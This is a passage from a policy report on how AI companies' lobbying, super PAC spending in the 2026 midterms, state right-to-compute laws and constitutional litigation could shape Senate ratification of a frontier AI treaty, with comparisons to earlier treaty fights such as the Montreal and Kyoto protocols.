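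Advocacy nonprofits can advertise about policy and do some election work, generally without naming their donors. They can also give to super PACs, which report the nonprofit as the donor, so the public doesn't learn where the money originally came from. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The group campaigns for stricter rules on political money, but much of its estimate is based on public filings.

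### What the companies spend on lobbying

Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives lobbying spending totals by company for the second quarter of 2026. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group, has reproduced Issue One's figures for the first quarter.

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million |
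| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

In the second quarter these six companies paid for 324 lobbyists, about three for every five members of Congress. Spending rose again in the third quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's totals should not be mixed with Issue One's, because POGO must be counting something that Issue One leaves out. POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies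 spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million.

The table overstates how much Meta and Alphabet spend on AI lobbying, since they also lobby on children's safety, privacy and much else. Nvidia has a narrower agenda, and in its official report for the first quarter, Nvidia (2026) named the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, the annual defence bill and export controls. Its five lobbyists included a former official in Trump's first White House and a former aide to Senator Amy Klobuchar, who has since co-written a draft AI safety bill. They contacted both houses of Congress, four departments and several White House offices.

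Nvidia's lobbying report listed neither a treaty nor the State Department, which would run treaty talks. This is unsurprising because the report covers the months before Trump's May trip to Beijing. The reports due in January 2027 will be the first to cover a full quarter after the United States and China agreed on their AI dialogue. If chip or cloud companies start listing the State Department, that may be an early sign that they are taking a treaty seriously.

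The companies do not all lobby for the same policies. Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls and AI safety standards among the issues Anthropic lobbied on. The two companies want opposite policies on chip exports, so their combined spending is a poor guide to what Congress hears.

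The disclosures also miss some of the most valuable access. An executive who spends less than a fifth of his working time for the company on lobbying does not have to register as a lobbyist, so Jensen Huang could meet the president without registering. Issue One notes that Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Marc Andreessen and Larry Ellison of Oracle all sit on a White House advisory council. Such access would help a company most before a president commits to a treaty. Once the treaty is in the Senate, the company needs the support of senators, whom election money is meant to influence.

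### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. After the first quarter of 2026, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that the network had announced more than $140 million in total. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) names other supporters, including Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity.

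The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. It spends through one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It follows the method of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that raised a very large sum, rewarded friendly candidates in both parties and attacked a few hostile ones. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, is also a spokesman for Fairshake.

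Money is often hard to trace after it leaves the network. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, says Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliate of Leading the Future, doesn't have to name its donors. It pays for issue advertising, which promotes a policy without telling people how to vote. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, it planned to spend at least $10 million by the spring on advertisements promoting federal rules over state ones.

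A group like this would suit a campaign against a treaty. It could advertise in an undecided senator's state even when no election is near. A company that had publicly asked for international standards could also pay for the advertisements anonymously.

Innovation Council Action, a separate nonprofit that David Sacks supports, planned to score legislators on how far they back Trump's AI agenda and to use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. It could easily add a treaty vote to the scorecard.

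### Meta's committees and Public First

Meta runs its own committees and has concentrated on state politics. In 2025 it started a California committee with $20 million and a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates who favour the industry. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races that year, partly through two newer committees, one for each party. State legislators do not vote on treaties, so this money is the least relevant to ratification, but it shows that Meta is willing to spend company money on elections when a rule might affect it.

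Public First is Leading the Future's main opponent and wants stronger safeguards. Its central organisation is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which had more than $50 million in the spring of 2026, according to Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps to lead it. The only donor it has disclosed is Anthropic, which gave $20 million early in the year. The nonprofit is tied to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the bipartisan committee more than $2 million. Some OpenAI staff were therefore giving money to oppose Leading the Future, which their company's president was funding.

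*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter. Even if none of that came from Anthropic, the restriction matters less than it seems, because a gift that covers the nonprofit's other costs lets it spend more of its remaining money on elections.

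None of these groups appears to have campaigned for or against an international AI treaty. Their published aims concern domestic law, and Public First's support for chip export controls is probably the closest either network comes to foreign policy. Leading the Future's founding statement promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". That promise was written with American regulation in mind, but the group's donors could use the same argument against a treaty's compute limit.

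### The 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, Stan reports, citing the writer Molly White's tracker. The $250 million figure in many accounts includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent its money very differently.

The AI networks spent most heavily in primaries. Sledge's analysis of federal records found that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million there, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Stan's figures are a little higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him.

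Bores, whom Leading the Future had singled out, lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted AI regulation. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponents and still lost, so the race is poor evidence that money decides elections. It does show other legislators how much hostile advertising an AI bill can attract. Some of the advertisements attacked Bores's earlier job at Palantir instead of his AI bill, citing the company's work for immigration authorities. A senator who voted for a treaty might also face advertisements about unrelated issues.

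The networks became more cautious after June. Late in October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October and eventually spent about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. That explanation is plausible, because voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, and Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

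*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers the competitive races individually, so AI money can be separated from crypto money. AI groups had spent in six of the Senate races.

| Senate race | Candidate whom AI groups supported | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | Darline Graham, Republican | Nearly $4.1 million | Lost |
| Michigan | Mike Rogers, Republican | Just over $1 million | Lost |
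| Maine | Susan Collins, Republican | $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa | Ashley Hinson, Republican | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas | Roger Marshall, Republican | $81,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska | Pete Ricketts, Republican | $263,000, in the primary | Won |

Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in South Carolina, according to Stan. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline". Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, provided most or all of the spending in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. The money in Nebraska, the one win, came from Public First, which wants more regulation and is not on the same side as the committees that lost in South Carolina.

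Public First had mixed results in competitive House races. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who then lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 in the primary to help an Alabama Republican, who went on to lose in November.

These results don't show that AI money hurts the candidates it supports. Democrats won both houses, and Republicans lost many close races where AI groups spent little or nothing. An $81,000 gift is also trivial in a Senate campaign. The South Carolina spending was large enough to matter, but one race can't show whether Graham would have done better or worse without it.

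### Why a win rate says little

A spokesman for Fairshake, a political committee, claimed that its candidates won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) divides the races by how close they were expected to be. White's tracker counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning towards one party. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A committee choosing at random between two evenly matched candidates in each competitive race would expect to win about nine of the 18.

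Fairshake is a cryptocurrency group, but any win rate for Leading the Future would have the same problem. Leading the Future also spent mostly in safe seats, and a committee can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway.

A low win rate would not prove that the money had failed, either. A senator who wins a safe seat by thirty points may still be grateful for $200,000 and take the donor's call. To measure influence, a researcher would need to estimate how legislators would have acted without the money, for example by comparing those facing re-election with those about to retire. Nobody seems to have done this yet for AI money.

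### Deterring legislators

Networks like Leading the Future can also influence legislators without spending money on their races. A senator deciding whether to support an AI bill may consider what happened to Bores and the chance of being targeted next. If this keeps the senator quiet, the network doesn't need to spend anything, so election records contain almost no trace of successful deterrence.

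The best evidence that election spending can influence Congress comes from cryptocurrency. Fairshake and its allies spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and Brown lost. The next summer, the Senate voted 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour, to pass a bill the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. Some of those Democrats surely liked the bill on its merits, but Brown's defeat very likely influenced at least one of them.

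Then in 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to stop him. White argues that much of the leverage of the industry's committees came from legislators' fear of them, and that Brown's return has weakened it. Leading the Future never had a victory as impressive as Fairshake's in 2024, so legislators probably feared it less to begin with.

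Legislators who want AI regulation have shown few visible signs of being deterred. December's three frontier AI bills all leave stronger state laws in place, although Leading the Future's main demand is to override such laws. But nobody can count the legislators who considered sponsoring a bill and decided against it. Senator John Kennedy complained that his Republican colleagues had "no appetite" for AI legislation, but their reluctance could reflect fear of donors, loyalty to Trump or ordinary dislike of regulation.

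### A vote that 34 senators can block

Deterrence would be more useful against a treaty than against a bill, because opponents need so few votes. If 25 senators would vote against a compute limit regardless of spending, opponents would need only nine more. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, or about $2.2 million for each of those nine, which is not much for a Senate race. But it could instead threaten to spend all of it against whichever treaty supporter looked weakest at the next election, and every undecided senator would have to consider that risk.

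The threat would frighten some senators more than others, because they serve six-year terms. If the vote came in 2027, about a third of the Senate would face voters the following year. Brown is in this group because he won only the remainder of a term. The Democrats who won in South Carolina, Michigan, Iowa, Texas, Maine and Kansas would not face voters again until 2032, and by then people might have forgotten the treaty vote. Opponents would therefore do better to delay the vote until the senators they needed were closer to an election they worried about.

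Supporters would also need Republican senators, many of whom represent states where a Democrat has little chance of winning. These senators have more reason to fear a primary than a general election. Fewer people vote in primaries, and advertising may have more effect. The AI networks already know how to spend in them. A Republican who supported a treaty with China might face a challenger with Leading the Future's money and Trump's endorsement, and it would be hard to tell which had hurt the senator more.

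Public First could reduce the threat by promising to defend senators who voted yes. It would probably do so for a testing treaty, but it is much less likely to for a compute limit, because Anthropic, its only disclosed corporate donor, prefers testing. Unless a new donor appeared, a compute limit might therefore have the least money supporting it, and chip and cloud companies would fight it hardest. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that tech workers support, wants strong AI safety rules, but it had less than $400,000 in mid-2026.

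The industry's unpopularity could help a treaty's supporters more than any donor could. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres near them. A senator under attack from Leading the Future could make the network's donors the subject of the race, as Andrews did with data centres in South Carolina. The network would presumably run advertisements about China rather than defend AI companies.

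An AI super PAC might not need to campaign against the treaty. Senators who distrust every agreement with China would vote no without its pressure, and if there were already 34 of them, enough to block ratification, election money would not change the result. It would matter most if the treaty were within a few votes of passing.

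## How could states and courts be used against a treaty?

States do not vote on treaties. The Constitution makes a valid treaty part of the supreme law of the land, and state judges must follow it even when it conflicts with state law. According to the American Society of International Law, the Supreme Court has long held that laws Congress passes to carry out a treaty also override conflicting state law. State officials who oppose a frontier AI treaty therefore can't cancel it, but they can pressure senators, withhold help and sue, and companies can sue too.

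### Three Supreme Court cases

Critics of treaties have long objected that, under *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the president and the Senate can use a treaty to give Congress powers it would otherwise lack. In 1913 Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, but federal judges struck it down as an intrusion on the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law in 1918 to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new law, and lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if a treaty is valid, a law necessary and proper to carry it out is valid too. In 1954 the Senate came within one vote of approving a constitutional amendment to limit the force of international agreements at home.

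A president's power to enforce a treaty without Congress is much narrower, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) shows. The International Court of Justice had ruled that 51 Mexican prisoners were entitled to have American courts review their cases, because officials had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with the state. It held that a treaty binds American courts only if Congress has passed a law to implement it or the treaty was meant to apply directly, and that a presidential memorandum cannot substitute for either.

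Opponents who lost the ratification vote could therefore prevent American courts from enforcing much of an AI treaty by stalling the implementing law. The president would still have powers under existing statutes, such as the export controls that officials used against Anthropic in June 2026, but a general cap on training would probably need new legislation.

The third case began when Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover her actions, because Congress had not clearly indicated that it should reach a purely local crime. The court left *Missouri v. Holland* unchanged. According to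 *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, only three justices wanted courts to limit the treaty power itself, and only two wanted to narrow Congress's power to implement treaties. At least four of the nine justices have since left the court, so this count is a poor guide to how it would vote now.

Overturning *Missouri v. Holland* might not help opponents of an AI treaty much, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce without a treaty. A company that rents millions of dollars' worth of chips to train a product it will sell nationwide is plainly engaged in commerce. (In Bond's case, the government had given up the commerce argument.) A ban on research would be easier to challenge, since someone who works out a better training algorithm at home may not have bought or sold anything. Congress would have to state very clearly that the law covers such individuals,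 or a court might interpret it to exclude them.

### What states can do

| Action | Legal effect | Political effect |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution urging senators to vote no | None | Gives an undecided senator a reason to oppose the treaty |
| Refusal to help with enforcement | Federal agencies must do the work themselves | Shows local hostility |
| Suit by an attorney general | Could delay or narrow the implementing law, if a court agrees to hear the case | Attracts attention even if it fails |
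| Right-to-compute law | Restricts state and local officials, but not Congress | Spreads the idea that computing is a basic right |
| Law rejecting an international body | Stops state agencies from helping that body | Lets legislators take a stand on sovereignty |

Until 1913 state legislatures chose U.S. senators, and some also told them how to vote. Voters now elect senators, so a state legislature's resolution against a treaty is only advice. A senator already looking for a reason to vote no could still cite it.

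States have a stronger legal position when they refuse to help. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order local sheriffs to carry out federal background checks on gun buyers. The same rule would stop Congress from ordering state police or utility regulators to look for hidden chips. That limit would matter most for the electricity records that Parshall would use to find small secret clusters. But Congress could order private power companies to hand over those records, or offer states money for their help. A state university with a large cluster would have to obey the same cap as a company.

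State attorneys general can sue over a federal law, but they have to show that it harms their state. Virginia tried to create such a harm in 2010 by passing a law that said its residents could not be required to buy health insurance, which President Obama's health care law would soon require. Virginia sued and won before a trial judge, but a federal appeals court threw the case out in 2011, holding that a state cannot acquire a right to sue just by passing a law against a federal one. A state that passed a right-to-compute law and then sued over a compute limit would face the same problem. It would have a stronger case if the limit restricted a computing cluster that the state owned.

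### Montana's right to compute

Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in 2025. State senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored it, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". That is close to the strictest test American courts apply to laws that limit basic rights. The act covers chips, software and algorithms, among other things.

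The Montana act would do almost nothing to stop a treaty. Its definition of "government entity" covers only the state and its local governments, and it provides that nothing in it preempts federal law. It also protects only "lawful purposes", so it would not protect a training run that federal law had banned. At most, it might prevent a Montana county from requiring a data centre to register its chips to get a building permit.

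Even within Montana, a later legislature can repeal the act or declare that a new restriction meets its test. A constitutional amendment would be harder to get around. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) lists one proposed in New Hampshire, CACR 6.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, has based one on the Montana law. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* copies most of the law word for word, but leaves out the duty to have a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure. That duty was already a compromise, since the Montana bill originally required shutdown capabilities. ALEC's policy toolkit also warns against broad licensing regimes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence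 Policy Toolkit*. A testing treaty would probably need a similar regime for frontier developers.

Other states have been slower to act. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, sponsored by Representatives Fischer and Demetriou, would bind state agencies and local governments but exempt the legislature. It had cleared a committee but not the full House, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*. In New Hampshire, Representative Ammon and four colleagues introduced a bill that would shift the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. Morabito praised that change on ALEC's behalf in *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*. The bill did not become law, and legislators sent it for further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) mentions other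 bills in South Carolina and Virginia.

These bills could still help opponents politically. A senator from a state with such a law could argue that a treaty would take away a right the state had recognised. Meta already spends heavily on state elections, and chip and cloud companies could support more such bills for far less than a national campaign would cost. But none of the bills mentions a treaty, and most of their supporters' arguments concern state and local rules.

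### State laws against international bodies

State officials have already campaigned against one proposed treaty. In May 2024, 22 Republican attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, wrote to President Biden to oppose the World Health Organization's draft pandemic agreement and changes to its health regulations (Montana Department of Justice, 2024). They argued that the WHO would gain power over American policy, that the Constitution leaves public health to the states, and that the agreements would lay the foundations for global surveillance. They conceded that the latest draft was far better than earlier ones but feared that the worst provisions could return.

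Opponents could reuse most of that letter against a compute-limit treaty with few changes. The surveillance argument would be easier to make if the treaty required a chip registry and reports on cloud customers. The argument about states' powers would be weaker, because trade in chips and relations with China are plainly federal matters.

Republican governors sent a similar letter, published by the Montana Governor's Office (2024). According to The Washington Stand, a conservative news site, 24 governors and 49 Republican senators signed letters against the WHO's plans. The 49 were all the Republicans then in the Senate, where 34 votes can block a treaty. State opponents can also move into national office. Ashley Moody, who signed as Florida's attorney general, entered the US Senate in January 2025.

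Some states went further and passed laws. The Louisiana Legislature's *Jurisdiction of certain international organizations* (2024) denies the WHO, the UN and the World Economic Forum any authority in Louisiana. State senator Thomas Pressly introduced the bill. The Tenth Amendment Center (2024), which campaigns for states' rights, described the bill's ban on state and local cooperation as the practical step. The Idaho Legislature's *World Health Organization Mandates* (2025) provides that nobody can compel Idaho to help enforce WHO mandates.

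The bans on cooperation are probably valid, for the same reason that sheriffs could refuse to check gun buyers. The declarations about jurisdiction cannot override a treaty that the United States has ratified, and they would not apply to a new body set up by Washington and Beijing unless it belonged to the UN. Not every Republican legislature wants such a law. A similar bill passed Utah's House 55 to 11 but failed in the state Senate 12 to 17, according to the Better Utah Institute.

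### What companies could argue in court

Lawsuits by companies would threaten a treaty more than lawsuits by states, because companies could show direct harm and rely on the Bill of Rights. The Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that no agreement with a foreign country can override those rights. A company would normally have to wait for Congress to pass the implementing law before suing, which would be too late to affect the Senate's vote. But a judge could then suspend part of the law for years while the case continued. Since a 2025 ruling, such orders generally protect only the parties that sued, but the industry has only about half a dozen leading developers, so those parties might include most of the companies the law was meant to restrain.

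**Speech.** In 2000, a federal appeals court held in a case about encryption software that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Developers could argue that training a model produces speech, so a cap on training restricts speech. The best answer is that a cap limits the number of computing operations, regardless of what the model will output. Courts often uphold such rules if they serve an important purpose and restrict little more speech than necessary.

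This answer does not work for Scher and colleagues' ban on research, which would stop people from developing and sharing particular ideas. The government's best precedent would be a 1979 order that stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. But the government dropped that case once similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court approved the order. A testing treaty that delayed the release of open model weights would be in between. Short deadlines and a quick appeal to a judge would make it easier to defend.

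The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. Chip owners could argue that a cap destroys the value of clusters they bought for training. The government would reply that they still own the chips and can use them for inference. It could also cite *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), which concerned the same bird law that Missouri had challenged. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government ban the sale of feathered artefacts made before the birds were protected, without paying the owners, because the owners could still keep and display the artefacts.

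Chip owners would have a much stronger claim if a treaty forced them to hand over or destroy their chips. Even then, the usual remedy is money, so the treaty could stay in force, but the cost could give opponents an argument in Congress. Compensation for a tenth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 would be about $65 billion.

**Inspections.** The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if an owner refuses to let them in. The Court makes an exception for a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as firearms and mining, but data centres would probably not qualify.

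Congress could solve this by providing for warrants in the implementing law, as it did for the chemical weapons treaty. An inspector would not need evidence of a crime, because the 1978 ruling allows a judge to issue a warrant for a site chosen under a neutral plan, such as random selection. An AI treaty would need fast warrants, though, because a company could stop a banned training run before the inspectors arrived.

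### The fight over state AI laws

The industry would find it awkward to defend states' rights against a treaty, because much of it supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea for the ban to a 2024 post by Adam Thierer, who later co-wrote the case against AI treaties with McBride. Thierer has also promoted a broad "right to compute" for 34 years, according to the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*.

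The ban passed the House in May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote it to satisfy budget rules. Under his version, states that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million of new federal money, and states that took any of that money would also risk their share of a $42.5 billion broadband fund. This would have put the most pressure on small rural states. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the larger fund, but Montana's share equalled 22% of its state budget, while New York's equalled 0.3%.

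OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had asked the White House to override state AI laws. TechNet had suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. American Edge, a group funded by Meta, told reporters it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the ban on state AI laws. An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that the idea came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies wanted it too but feared looking greedy.

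Resistance to the ban was unusually broad, including 40 state attorneys general from both parties, many Republican governors, the House Freedom Caucus and more than 140 civil society groups. The Texas Tribune named Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as its strongest Republican opponents in the Senate. Texas had just passed its own AI law, and state senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, called Cruz's provision "federal overreach". The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* also quotes the National Conference of State Legislatures, the Teamsters union and Dario Amodei, who called the ban "far too blunt an instrument".

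Shortly before the vote, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt some child-safety laws, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. The more useful figure is the four Republican votes the Democrats needed if they stayed united.

### Why states' rights could help either side

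Companies asked for a single national rule in 2025, and a treaty's implementing law would provide one. A company that told Congress that fifty sets of rules were unworkable would have trouble objecting that a treaty would override the states. It could instead argue on sovereignty grounds that Americans should write the national rule, or leave the states' rights argument to state attorneys general.

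Some of the industry's allies want to limit both state and federal government. The Center for Data Innovation supports right-to-compute laws and also a federal ban on state AI laws. These positions are consistent if the aim is less regulation, but they are not a defence of states' rights. Cruz's record is more consistent than it looks, because as the lawyer for Texas in the Medellín case he argued that a president acting alone could not override state law, while in 2025 he wanted Congress to override it.

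State officials have been more consistent in defending their own powers. Of the 56 attorneys general, counting those of the District of Columbia and the territories, 22 signed the letter against the WHO and 40 opposed the moratorium, so at least six offices must have done both. These officials might oppose a treaty that replaced state AI laws but accept one that left stricter state laws in place. Officials in states such as California and New York, which already regulate frontier developers, might even campaign for a treaty that left those laws in place. Companies would probably prefer one that replaced them.

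Local opposition to data centres could also help the treaty's supporters. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed seven bills on data centres, after vetoing earlier ones. LAist's *Newsom clamps down on California data centers as voters turn against* (2026) linked the change to a growing public backlash. *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the new laws require operators to disclose their water use, pay for electricity grid upgrades and face additional environmental review. Communities across the state were also moving to ban or pause new data centres. Even Montana's right-to-compute act lets local governments act against nuisances from data centres, and the Ohio bill has a similar exception.

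Treaty supporters could tell these voters that a cap on training would reduce the pressure to build data centers. A senator might find that easier to defend at home than an argument about superintelligence. But people who object to noise and electricity bills do not necessarily care about AI safety, and they might lose interest if a company moved its project to another county. A treaty that concentrated chips in a few monitored sites could also make these problems worse for people living nearby.

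## What happened when industry took sides in earlier treaty fights?

American companies have taken sides on treaties before, including treaties that restricted their products or opened their plants to foreign inspectors. In each of the five cases below, the outcome matched the position of most of the affected industry. This is weaker evidence of corporate power than it seems, because senators and officials often had their own reasons for the same decision.

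| Treaty | What it required of firms | Main industry groups | Their main tools | Security agencies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Halve production of ozone-damaging chemicals | Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, opposed and then in favour | Lobbying officials, doubts about the science | Little at stake | Approved 83 to 0 in 1988 |
| Kyoto Protocol | Emit less carbon dioxide | Global Climate Coalition, opposed | Cost studies, advertising, lobbying | Wanted exemptions and got some | Never sent to the Senate |
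| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declare chemicals and admit inspectors | Chemical Manufacturers Association, in favour | Help with drafting, a letter from chief executives | Military chiefs in favour, several former defence secretaries opposed | Approved 74 to 26 in 1997 |
| Biological weapons protocol | Declare laboratories and admit visitors | Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, opposed to routine visits | Advice to American negotiators | Feared for biodefence secrets | Rejected by the president in 2001 |
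| Kigali Amendment | Use fewer climate-warming refrigerants | Refrigeration makers and the US Chamber of Commerce, in favour | Jobs forecasts, a scorecard of votes | Little at stake | Approved 69 to 27 in 2022 |

### The Montreal Protocol and DuPont

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, and manufacturers used them in foams and solvents. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to freeze production, then cut it by 20% by 1994 and by another 30% by 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. DuPont made more CFCs than any other company, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

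For years DuPont and the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users, argued that the science did not justify further limits. In September 1986 both accepted the idea of an international limit, partly because American producers faced rules at home that their European and Japanese competitors might escape. An environmental group's lawsuit had forced the Environmental Protection Agency to decide by a fixed date whether to regulate CFCs further, and a treaty would bind those competitors too. DuPont also hoped to sell substitutes, but they would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. The Montreal Protocol also stopped members from importing CFCs from countries that had not joined.

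The armed forces used related chemicals called halons to put out fires in aircraft and armoured vehicles, but the protocol only froze halon production. The serious resistance in Washington came from other departments. Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show strong disagreements within the administration, which Reagan settled in favour of a strong treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later argued that American leadership was vital to winning a firm timetable for the cuts.

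The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol on 14 March 1988 after two minutes of debate. Ten days earlier, DuPont's chairman had written to three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. The day after the vote, a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. People usually remember this reversal, but it came too late to influence the Senate. DuPont's smaller change of position in 1986 probably did help, because it left no large company fighting the treaty. But scientists had announced the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and a popular Republican president wanted the treaty, so the Senate might well have approved it over DuPont's objections.

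### Kyoto and the Byrd-Hagel resolution

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have required the United States to cut its average annual greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 7% below their 1990 level. Coal companies had no substitute to sell, and oil companies, car makers and power companies had few. Many of them belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, which formed in 1989. It publicised estimates of the economic cost of cutting emissions, questioned the science and sent lobbyists to the international talks.

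In July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted on a resolution by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (1997), a think tank opposed to the treaty, the resolution said the Senate would reject any agreement that bound industrialised countries without also binding developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Governments had already agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the new treaty would place no new obligations on developing countries, so the resolution ruled out the treaty that diplomats had set out to write.

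The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour, none against and five senators not voting. A newspaper article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997) put the number of sponsors at 65, just short of the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty.

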